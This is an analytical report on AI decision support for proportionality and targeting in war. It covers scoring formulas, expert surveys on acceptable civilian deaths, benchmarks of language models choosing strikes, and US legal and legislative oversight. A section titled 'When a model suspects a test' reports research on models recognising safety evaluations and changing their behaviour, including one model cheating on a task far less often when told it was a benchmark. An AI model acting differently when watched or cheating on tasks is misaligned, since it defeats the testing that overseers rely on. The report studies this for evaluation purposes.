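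The paper gives two rules. The first marks a decision as risky if the attack would cause collateral damage and the enemy system's data quality scores 0.5 or less. The second calls for measures to reduce the harm if its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "severe". Maathuis and Cools do not explain why they chose 0.5 and 0.75.

They tried the model on one invented case, a cyberattack on an enemy decision-support system that shared computing resources with civilian emergency services. They set the data quality at 0.45 and the probability of harm at 0.81, and rated the harm as severe. Both rules applied, and the model's output was to mitigate the harm, for example by delaying the malware until someone could temporarily disconnect the civilian systems. If the threshold in the second rule had been 0.85, the output would not have included mitigation.

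The second rule as printed also matches only the word "severe". Maathuis and Cools's scale extends to "catastrophic" destruction, so the worst cases would need another rule to trigger the same response. The first rule would also be hard to apply in practice, because an attacker could rarely measure the quality of the data inside an enemy's network.

Neither rule includes military advantage, although the ontology has a category for it. A commander would get the same flags for an attack on an air-defence network as for one on a minor supply-planning tool. The rules therefore can't test proportionality. They only prompt the commander to look for ways to reduce the harm, which doesn't require anyone to decide how many deaths an advantage is worth.

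### A score that fell because trust fell

Maathuis and Cools's *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates an officer and an AI assistant assessing proportionality together. In the scenario, a cyberattack would disable the command servers of an air-defence network for 60 minutes so that aircraft could enter the airspace. The network is in a coastal city and shares infrastructure with civilians, so the attack could also cut hospital data links and disrupt maritime traffic control.

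The simulation tracks six quantities and gives each a starting value. They are the officer's expertise (0.50), the assistant's competence (0.40), their shared awareness of the situation (0.25), the officer's trust in the assistant (0.40), the assistant's authority (0.20) and the officer's mental workload (0.30). Equations then change these values over time. The assistant's authority, for example, changes at a rate of

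*0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty*

Uncertainty about the environment is 0.35, so the initial rate is 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, and the assistant gains authority. The three weights represent the oversight policy in the invented scenario.

For the first 30 minutes, the proportionality score was slightly positive. Then trust collapsed and the assistant lost its authority. Military advantage in the model depends partly on that authority, so the advantage became negative, while expected civilian harm stayed high. The score was positive for 44 per cent of the mission window. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the attack failed the legal test and that the team should delay, abandon or replan it.

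It is unclear why trust should have this effect. An officer's opinion of an assistant doesn't change how many patients depend on the hospital's data links. Lower trust might slow the operation and so reduce its military advantage, but the paper doesn't give the formula for the proportionality score, so readers can't check how much this would affect it. The 44 per cent figure also has no clear legal meaning, because it is the share of an hour for which the score was positive, while a commander has to decide whether the expected harm of the whole attack is excessive.

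The trust equation may contain another mistake. It subtracts a quantity labelled EQ, which probably stands for explanation quality. If so, better explanations from the assistant would reduce the officer's trust, which is the opposite of what the text describes. Such an error could have contributed to the collapse.

Maathuis and Cools consider the simulation a success partly because it behaved as military doctrine would lead them to expect, for example by withdrawing authority from the assistant under uncertainty. But the equation for authority already subtracts uncertainty, so this result mainly confirms that the program follows its equations.

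### How many deaths would experts accept?

One way to choose a value for *p* would be to ask people who know the law or have commanded troops. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment that did something similar. The *European Journal of International Law* published the full study as *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020).

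The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. They read about a country defending itself against an unjustified invasion. The country could attack either the enemy's main headquarters, which had considerable strategic value, or a fairly small air base, one of the enemy's three. Both targets were near densely populated areas, and participants were told that no attack causing less harm would bring the same advantage.

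For each target, participants first said whether it was a legitimate military objective. If they thought so, they could answer that the attack was permissible only if no civilians died, permissible up to a number of civilian deaths they chose, or permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. The researchers randomized the order of the two targets, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether the text mentioned a figure of 30 deaths.

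| | Academics | Officers | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: people who gave a number | 66 | 99 | 196 |
| Headquarters: median limit | 125 deaths | 50 deaths | 47.5 deaths |
| Headquarters: middle half of answers | 50 to 500 | 30 to 200 | 10 to 100 |
| Air base: median limit | 50 deaths | 50 deaths | 40 deaths |
| Air base: middle half of answers | 15 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 12 to 100 |

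The experts seemed to understand the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. According to Statman and colleagues, an earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016), also found experts sensitive to relevant considerations.

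But the experts disagreed widely about how many deaths to accept. A quarter of the academics who gave a limit for the headquarters said 50 or fewer, and another quarter said 500 or more. Statman and colleagues proposed a fairly lenient standard for agreement, under which the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles should be no larger than the median. When they split the academics and officers into Americans and others, none of the four groups met the standard for either target. The non-American academics came closest, with a gap 1.15 times the median for the headquarters, while the American officers' gap was 5.43 times the median. Americans in both professions generally accepted more deaths than their foreign counterparts and agreed less with one another.

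Only 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers gave a number for the headquarters, and the rest might have agreed more or less than those who answered. The descriptions were also short. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who wrote a response to the report, attributes some of the disagreement to different estimates of how much the attacks would achieve. Commanders with a full intelligence file might agree more closely about that, but the file would not remove the other causes he gives, the vagueness of the rule and people's conflicting moral intuitions.

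The answers make it difficult to choose *p*. If destroying the headquarters again scores 100 points, the middle half of the academics' answers correspond to values from 0.5 to 5, and the officers' from 0.3 to 2. The attack with 80 expected deaths would pass if *p* were set from the academics' median answer, but fail if it were set from the officers'. The answers also don't show how many points the headquarters deserves, because someone who accepts 125 deaths might be using 100 points and a *p* of 1.25, or 250 points and a *p* of 0.5. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan said of this kind of coefficient, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be".

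### What could anyone check a score against?

Engineers could train a program to imitate a panel of experts and report how often it matches the panel's judgments, but the result would depend on who was on the panel. If the program approved the attack with 80 expected deaths, more than half of the academics who gave a number would agree, while at least half of the officers would not.

The program's measured accuracy would also depend on what the engineers compare its answers with. Suppose that experts split 60 to 40 on every case and that the program always sides with the majority. It would match the majority verdict 100 per cent of the time, but it would match an expert chosen at random only 60 per cent of the time, which is the most any program could achieve. A commander who heard only the first figure would not learn that the experts were divided.

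Statman and colleagues treat agreement among experts as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable judgement, because even unanimous experts may share an error. If every member of a panel forgot that a strike would cut the power to a hospital, a program could match the panel perfectly and make the same omission. A later count can show whether an occupancy estimate was right, but not whether a verdict on excessiveness was.

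Whether "excessive" has a correct answer is a philosophical dispute. If it does, a panel's verdict is imperfect evidence of it. But the legal test is what a reasonable commander could have decided, and Zurek and colleagues accept that equally reasonable commanders may reach different conclusions about the same attack. More than one answer can then be lawful, and a panel can help show how wide the range is. About three-quarters of the officers who gave a number would accept 30 deaths in a strike on the headquarters, and about a quarter would accept 200. A single cut-off between those figures would hide this disagreement.

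Experts do agree about extreme cases. In a reply printed with the report, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman suggest that the treaty's drafters may have had only these in mind when they wrote "excessive". Engineers could use such cases to test a program. If it approved an attack expected to kill 500 civilians to destroy one supply truck, they would know it was faulty. But passing such tests would be very little evidence that the program handles disputed cases well, and those are the cases where a commander would most want advice.

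Court judgments would be a better source of disputed cases, but few exist. Kremnitzer proposes holding mock trials to make up for the shortage. The judges would have to give reasons, which would help programmers see which facts mattered. The verdicts would still be the opinions of a panel.

Amichai Cohen, an Israeli professor of international law, draws a different conclusion from the experiment in another response to the report. He argues that the rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders take care, and that the focus should be on what they did before and after an attack. A reviewer can check from records whether commanders took the required precautions and later investigated the deaths. But a commander could take every precaution and still knowingly accept far too many deaths, so checking the process cannot replace the proportionality test.

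*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a follow-up article on the experiment, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It suggests using virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with a person's character. This approach could help armies choose and train commanders, but it would not give programmers a value for *p*.

### Do numbers change the judgement?

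The legal scholars Dorsey, Woodcock, Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll object to scoring proportionality at all. They argue that it is a qualitative judgement, and that putting it into numbers changes how people reason. Woodcock is familiar with the modelling, having co-written an earlier paper with Zurek on computing proportionality for decision-support systems.

One reason to call the judgement qualitative is that there is no common unit. Zurek and colleagues themselves point out that it is unclear whether a health worker's death is graver than a farmer's, or whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying an occupied hotel. A fact's importance can also depend on circumstances. Damage to a clinic matters much more if every other clinic in the district has closed, and a program will account for this only if someone thought to include it.

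The objection about reasoning is that officers may compare numbers instead of judging whether a strike is proportionate. An officer who sees "expected harm 80, limit 100" may check only that 80 is less than 100, and never ask who chose the limit or whether this headquarters is worth those deaths. Harm that is hard to count, such as the loss of a neighbourhood's livelihoods, may also get less attention.

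The experiment offers limited evidence on this point. Some participants saw the figure of 30 deaths before they answered, and Statman and colleagues report that it influenced the academics and the public but not the officers. But their estimates of its effect are imprecise enough that chance could explain them. The experiment also did not test a computer-generated score, which might carry more authority than a number in a story.

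Defenders of scoring can reply that commanders already compare harm with advantage. An officer who would accept 20 deaths to destroy a headquarters but not 200 has a limit somewhere in between, even if the officer cannot state it. Writing the limit down lets other people examine it. A lawyer can object to setting *p* at 0.5, and anyone who reads the printed rules can notice an inequality that points the wrong way or a rule that overlooks catastrophic harm. Nobody can inspect an officer's intuition so closely. Staff could also calculate the ratios implied by past decisions and investigate a unit that accepted ten times as many deaths as others for the same kind of target.

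This is a good argument for making assumptions explicit, but it has weaknesses. If a machine-learning model scores harm and advantage, the visible rule only compares two numbers that nobody can fully explain. A lawyer who can read the value of *p* still cannot show that it is correct. An army might also keep the value secret from outsiders, since publishing it would reveal how many civilian deaths the army accepts for each kind of target.

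Because the experts disagree so much, a program has no good basis for a single verdict except in extreme cases. It could still do the arithmetic and show what the verdict depends on. For the headquarters, it could report that the attack passes only if *p* is at least 0.8, and that the attack has a 4 per cent chance of killing 800 people.

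## Language models tested on targeting decisions

A language model can produce an opinion on a strike without a formula for proportionality. An officer describes the situation in ordinary words, and the model suggests what to attack. Militaries already use such models in targeting. The US military, for example, added Claude to Maven, and Klare reports that the combined system could produce a new list of targets within minutes of an attack. Researchers have begun to test how language models choose targets when civilians are at risk, so far mostly with written scenarios.

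### Six invented countries at war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) simulates a war that begins when Oceana attacks its neighbour Eastland. One language model plays the governments of all six countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every government reads a summary of events and chooses up to three actions from a list of 30, as well as sending messages. Half of the actions are strikes, with five on military targets, such as an airbase, five on civilian targets, such as a hospital, and five on "dual-use" targets used by both soldiers and civilians, such as a power station. The model is prompted to treat its decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives.

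Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 67% | About 33% | 17% |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Drinkall treats a strike on a civilian target as crossing a red line because it appears to violate the rule of distinction. A strike on a dual-use target is in a grey zone because it may be lawful if the target qualifies as a military objective and the attacker respects proportionality and takes precautions.

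A simulation would contain 252 actions if all six governments used every action available to them, and choosing those actions at random would produce more than 40 strikes on civilian targets. So the models mostly avoided civilian targets, but none avoided them completely.

The civilian strikes came in clusters. Gemini's 27 all happened in five of its 30 simulations, and Llama's 104 happened in 20. Llama had civilian strikes in four times as many simulations as Gemini, but both models averaged about five in each simulation that had any.

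The choices also got worse as the war went on. The share of days on which at least one government chose a civilian strike rose from 2.5 per cent in the first four days to 25 per cent in the last five. For Llama, it rose from 7 to 47 per cent. A test covering only the opening day would have missed most of this.

Ten of each model's simulations were set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, with the scenario otherwise identical. The region had no detectable effect on civilian strikes. Compared with the South China Sea, however, Gemini chose 82 per cent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East, and Llama chose 48 per cent more in Eastern Europe. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten simulations per region. Gemini's true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 165 per cent.

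### What the casualty scores measure

Drinkall also gave each type of civilian and dual-use target a casualty score, the average death toll of three especially deadly attacks on such targets since 2015. Llama's strikes on these targets had an average score of 28.4, compared with 17.6 for Gemini's. Drinkall also recorded the worst strike in each simulation, and Llama's scored significantly higher than GPT-4o's.

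The scores are rough. A hospital scores 210 because that is the average death toll of the three attacks, which killed 471, 100 and 60 people. Without the deadliest one, it would score 80. The paper is also inconsistent about which targets score 64 and 86. The main text lists a commercial airport and a refugee camp, while the appendix lists a refugee camp and a school.

The average can also fall while the harm rises. A model that bombs one hospital has an average of 210. If it then bombs 20 bridges, which score 5 each, its average falls to about 15, although the total rises by 100. Strikes on military targets have no score, so a strike on a command bunker beside a school would add nothing to the total.

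Drinkall describes the scores as a measure of how much civilian harm a model tolerates, but intends them only for comparing models. Calling them a measure of tolerance may be too strong, because the published descriptions of the strikes contain no casualty figures, so a model's choice to bomb a hospital does not show that it would accept 210 deaths.

The study also has no human comparison. Officers playing the same game might have chosen more or fewer civilian strikes. Drinkall acknowledges that the game may have encouraged aggression because half of the options were strikes.

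### Newer models

The models Drinkall tested are now old, and their scores do not describe the models available in December 2026. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine others, most of them newer, in January and February 2026. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and replaced country names with labels such as "Nation A". Three experts in military law turned the legal rules into checklists, and three language models used the checklists to mark the answers.

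Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 per cent of the situations where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31 to 38.5 per cent. Compressing one of these to save memory lowered its score from 31 to 7.5 per cent, so the full version's test results would be a poor guide to how a compressed version on a soldier's device would perform. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, accounting for 38 per cent of the total. Reasoning step by step before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points among the models that could do it.

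I would not put much weight on the order of the top three. The judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. When checked on 27 scenarios, each judge disagreed with human experts on two to four, or 7 to 15 per cent. That is about as large as Claude's 8 per cent violation rate, although a majority vote among the judges may have removed some mistakes. The models also answered different sets of questions, because GPT-5.4 Pro refused 25 scenarios and Claude refused 11. In addition, a proportionality checklist allows only one answer in cases where experts can disagree widely, as the headquarters experiment showed.

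Another benchmark, *ARMOR 2025* (2026), is more like an exam on military rules. It tested 21 models on 519 questions based on the US law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations, and their results varied substantially. None of these tests shows whether models have improved since Drinkall's simulations, because each used different tasks and scoring. They all predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

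The model inside a targeting system can change for reasons unrelated to its test scores. According to Klare, by May 2026 the US military had barred Anthropic from providing services because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over its role. Any tests of Maven with Claude would have to be repeated with the replacement, since the number of civilian strikes in Drinkall's simulations varied almost fourfold depending on the model.

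### A perfect score and a false record

In these tests, the scenario supplies the facts. In Drinkall's simulation, for example, the list of actions labels one target as a refugee camp and describes the strike on it as causing "extensive civilian harm", so the model only has to reject that option.

The record for the school at Minab listed it as part of a naval base. A model with a perfect score on every legal benchmark could have read that record, applied the law correctly and recommended the strike. To avoid this error, it would have needed to treat the record as possibly wrong or check it against another source, which these tests do not measure. The tests also do not compare a model's forecast of how many people are in a real building with an actual count.

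A bad result is more informative than a good one, because a model that recommends bombing a clearly identified hospital should not be expected to handle a doubtful case well. But the result applies only to language models. *Stop Saying "AI"* argues that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always carry over to others. A language model's choices in a war game are no evidence of how well Lavender identifies militants or how well a detector finds vehicles in drone footage.

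### Three checks a reviewer could run

A reviewer can test a language model without knowing the right answer to a case, by looking at how its answers change.

Tests should repeat the same case, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. Someone who ran Drinkall's simulation once with Gemini would have had a five-in-six chance of seeing no civilian strikes, and would have needed 17 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), which tests reasoning about the human right to water, found that the results of newer, leading models also varied widely between runs.

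If a model recommends a strike in 14 runs out of 20, the commander should see that split, not just one answer. But agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model given the false Minab record 100 times could recommend the strike every time.

One check is to change a detail that makes no legal difference, such as the name of the region, the rank of the officer asking, or the order of two paragraphs. The time of day would be unsuitable because it affects how many people are likely to be in a building. Drinkall's comparison of regions is an example of this check. Li and colleagues also recorded a suggestive pattern of refusals. The three leading commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although Li and colleagues considered the violence comparable. This is weaker evidence than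 a test that changes only one detail, because the scenarios differed in more than their location.

The reviewer has to run both versions many times. Suppose a model recommends a strike in 12 of 20 runs with one region's name and in 8 of 20 with another's. If the name made no difference and the model were equally likely to recommend a strike or not, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four. If the counts were 120 and 80 out of 200 runs each, a gap at least that large would appear less than one time in 10,000.

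**Tests should remove a decisive fact and check whether the model asks for it.** Li and colleagues removed sentences at random from their scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6's decision-quality score fell from 0.84 with the full text to 0.74 with 40 per cent missing and 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. When more than 40 per cent was missing, the models did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. If the text no longer mentioned terrain or nearby civilians but still gave troop numbers, they often just compared the troop numbers.

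That score covers tactics, such as timing and the use of forces, and asking a question does not raise it. Removing sentences at random may also leave the most important fact in place. A reviewer could instead remove one chosen fact. For a building like the one at Minab, that could be the date someone last saw evidence of military use, and a good answer would ask for that date before recommending anything.

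The reviewer should also count how often the model requests more information when none is missing. A model that requests it in 18 of 20 incomplete cases and 17 of 20 complete ones is probably doing so regardless of whether anything is missing. If the count for complete cases is only 2, the model is detecting the missing information.

Contradictions were an even bigger problem in *WARBENCH*. When conflicting reports replaced 40 per cent of the tactical information, Claude's score fell to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other. At Minab, a database entry conflicted with an analyst's note from 2019, so connecting the two databases would not have been enough if the software then ignored the note.

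### When a model suspects a test

These checks rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does at work. But OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models' outputs often identify a test as an evaluation and include guesses about its purpose, and that the models' behaviour occasionally changes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that a Singapore laboratory also found several Chinese models that recognised safety tests and changed their behaviour.

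Reviewers can no longer assume that a model interprets a scenario as real, especially if it involves a fictional country such as Oceana. However, a model that identifies a scenario as a possible test may still respond as it would to a real one.

It is hard to predict which way a model's suspicion that it is being tested will push the results. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the first line of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark. peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold, an evaluator who labelled the task as a test would see about a fifth as much cheating as one who did not.

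OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

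In a targeting test, a model might choose more strikes if it treats the scenario as a war game to win, and fewer if it treats the scenario as a law exam. Neither result would reliably show how it would advise a commander.

A reviewer can reduce this problem by putting test cases into the software that staff normally use, in the same format as their real work. The test should exclude cases that the model could have read about, such as the Minab school. The reviewer can also compare the results with the model's past advice on similar real targets. If the model asked for a missing date in 18 of 20 test cases but in only 3 of 20 real ones, the reviewer should rely on the real cases.

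Reviewers should also keep monitoring the model once staff are using it, though this is becoming harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

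## Legal review and testing rules for targeting software

No treaty expressly requires an army to test a program that recommends targets before its officers rely on it. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review new weapons, and the Pentagon has testing rules for weapons that select targets by themselves. Neither requirement clearly covers software that only advises a commander. In 2026 members of Congress proposed extending the Pentagon's rules to such software.

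### Is advice a "means or method of warfare"?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify who should do the review or what evidence they need, and states do not have to publish the result. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but Pentagon rules require lawyers to review new weapons.

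Reviewers of a new bomb can examine its accuracy and how far its fragments fly. They ask whether forces could use it lawfully and leave the proportionality of each attack to the commander.

On a narrow reading, advisory software needs no legal review. The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare defines means of warfare as weapons, weapon systems and platforms that forces use for attack. A program that estimates how many people are in a house may inform an attack, but it does not carry one out. If everything that informs an attack counted as a means of warfare, lawyers would also have to review maps and weather forecasts.

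On a broad reading, "method" includes the way an army chooses its targets and weapons. Maven can rank targets and match them with munitions, so it may affect who dies as much as a missile's guidance system does. Lawyers would review a target classifier inside a missile, and it would be odd if they had no duty to review the same classifier on a computer at headquarters. This reading is convincing for software that nominates targets or chooses weapons, but much less so for a tool that only searches documents.

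Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points out that the duties to verify targets and limit civilian harm assume that the attacker can foresee how a capability will perform in the circumstances of its use. Those duties apply to every attack, so they are a reason to test targeting software whether or not it counts as a means of warfare.

Lawyers reviewing software could also approve it for one purpose and forbid it for another. They might allow the Israeli phone model for monitoring the evacuation of a district but not for estimating how many people are in one house. A general finding that the model is lawful "in some circumstances" would not help a commander about to bomb a house. To judge each use separately, the lawyers would need separate test results for each.

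Tests of targeting software need to include the people who use it. Blanchard and Bruun describe the risk from advisory tools as indirect, because a false identification causes harm only if a person acts on it. Testers therefore need to know how often the software is wrong and how often its users catch the mistake.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American testing rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Under the 2023 edition, a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts. They must test it again if its behaviour changes,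 for example because it has learned from new data. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called similar wording in a Senate bill a "loophole" that would probably make the bill meaningless.

The directive's 2023 edition covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and excludes systems that are not weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may find possible targets and show them to the operator. The directive covers that software because it is part of the weapon, but a separate planning program could do the same job and fall outside the directive.

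Lawmakers also seem to read the directive this way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal to extend the directive to AI that supports operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to attack. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst, told the magazine this would be a "big change".

The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so the committees should know which edition is in force.

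The memorandum also orders testing of AI across the national security agencies. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions", but does not specify who chooses the conditions. A target detector that is reliable in a desert could be useless in a town. The memorandum mentions reducing harm to civilians as a benefit of AI, but does not require anyone to measure that harm. Its accountability section makes commanders responsible for protecting Americans' civil liberties and privacy, but does not mention civilians near a target.

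The government is largely responsible for testing. Palantir has said it is not responsible for the data behind Maven. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under such a contract, a company that considered its model untested for choosing targets could warn the Pentagon but not forbid the use.

### Fewer testers and a closed programme

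Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to assess independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, and the office oversees them for major programmes and reports to Congress.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. In his memo, he called some of its functions redundant and non-essential, and said they slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The next year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. At about the same time, a Senate committee proposed making the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons and military AI work in realistic conditions.

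Another office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, writes guidance on testing AI but is also responsible for speeding up the use of AI. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a sworn statement that the office's head gave in June 2026 in a lawsuit against xAI. According to the statement, a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Those figures measure the pace of the campaign, but a reviewer would also need to know how many of the targets were correct.

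The Pentagon has also dismantled much of the programme that could have supplied better data about civilians. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the plan the Pentagon published in 2022 called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack. A current map could have given commanders data specific to a target and its surroundings. Testers could also have compared a model's occupancy estimates with the map without waiting for a strike.

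The administration ended the programme in 2025, as Hegseth made "lethality" a top priority. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. That is plausible, but nobody can measure the effect because the mapping was never fully in place.

According to its own text, the plan was "scalable" to a large war, but retired general David Deptula doubted this, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The administration sought to close the programme's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but an official told the magazine that only Congress could repeal the law requiring the center. Just Security reports that the legal and policy framework still exists on paper, with far fewer resources.

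Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, testers cannot compare software's forecasts with what happened in earlier British strikes.

### What Congress has proposed

Senators introduced several bills on military AI before the annual defence bill reached the Senate. The table uses Just Security's analysis of those bills and of the House and Senate versions of the defence bill.

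| Proposal | Software that only advises | Testing or review | Evidence about a particular setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Focus is on autonomous weapons | Tests throughout a system's life | No clear requirement |
| Schiff | Focus is on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Tests with a realistic civilian presence, and of how people work with the system | Partly |
| Slotkin | Not covered by its testing rule | For a waiver, an autonomous weapon's error rate must be no higher than a trained human's | Only if the comparison uses that setting |
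| Gillibrand | Covers military AI broadly | Tests throughout a system's life, and human review of uncertain outputs | No clear requirement |
| Kelly | Focus is on weapons | Design and tests that help people understand and control the system | No clear requirement |
| Kelly and Cotton | Covers the effects of AI on its users | A study of skills and performance | No |
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Covers AI used in targeting | Tests in realistic operational environments, and a review of the risk to "nontargets" | Partly |
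| House defence bill, section 1524 | Explicitly covered | The Pentagon would write the rules | Left to the Pentagon |

Schiff's bill comes closest to the test that a model like the Israeli one would need, because a realistic civilian presence would include families who had gathered in a few houses, leaving the rest of the street empty. But the bill mainly covers weapons, and a realistic exercise cannot reproduce every place where forces might use a system.

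Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, has one provision on individual cases, which would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review. This would help only if the software could detect when its output was uncertain. A program that read the false database entry for the school at Minab might have assigned full confidence to its output.

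Slotkin's bill contains the only numerical comparison, but the result depends heavily on the test conditions. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In snow, its accuracy fell to 30 per cent. Suppose that a later version scores 90 per cent in clear weather but still only 30 per cent in snow. If 5 per cent of the test images show snow, it would score 87 per cent overall and beat the analysts, even though it would give a commander in a snowstorm the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time.

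The comparison would also apply only when the Pentagon wanted to waive the bill's ban on autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The Senate defence bill adopted the ban without the waiver, which makes the ban stricter but presumably also removes the error-rate comparison.

The Senate defence bill would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. Its rules on human control are harder to apply to software that only gives advice. Commanders would have to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", but an occupancy model doesn't use force, and a commander who switched it off could still believe its last estimate.

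None of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before the military starts using an AI system. Just Security also finds little in them about how AI shapes the target list before anyone decides to attack, or about what happens when there are more recommendations than staff can check.

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of a compromise between its own defence bill and the one the House passed in July. Negotiators can drop or rewrite any section, so the earlier proposals cannot be treated as law. The compromise, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes sections on the availability of the operational testing office's annual reports, a repository for testing and evaluation, and alternative testing procedures for certain programmes. These could make test results easier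 to find, but the repository's usefulness will depend on the tests it contains.

Lawmakers can also ask questions without passing a law. In October the senior minority members of two House committees questioned President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations and requested a closed briefing on topics that included the retention of AI-related documents, contracts with suppliers and cybersecurity safeguards (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published on 2 November, lists questions for Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians. Such questions do not oblige the Pentagon to test anything, but they could reveal whether evidence exists for a particular use if members press for figures and the conditions in which testers obtained them.

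### Proposals to states

In June 2026 states and other groups met in Geneva for informal exchanges on military AI under a UN General Assembly resolution. In its briefing for that meeting, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states had put safeguards in place. It also asked states to develop common practices for testing, legal review, audits and reviews after an attack.

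The briefing warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system in another. This is a clear reason to require evidence from the setting where a system will be used, though the briefing's recommendations do not set an acceptable error rate or a testing method. A moratorium would prevent mistakes caused by software's untested recommendations, but depending on how states defined "basis", it might also stop them using software that warns of a school beside a target.

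Blanchard and Bruun, writing for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, are more cautious. They set out three options for states: include advisory tools in existing talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or take no specific approach. They recommend considering whether separate talks are necessary, drawing on lessons from the autonomous weapons debate, and commissioning research on what remains unknown. That research could produce evidence about particular settings, but the recommendations would not require an army to have such evidence before using a system.

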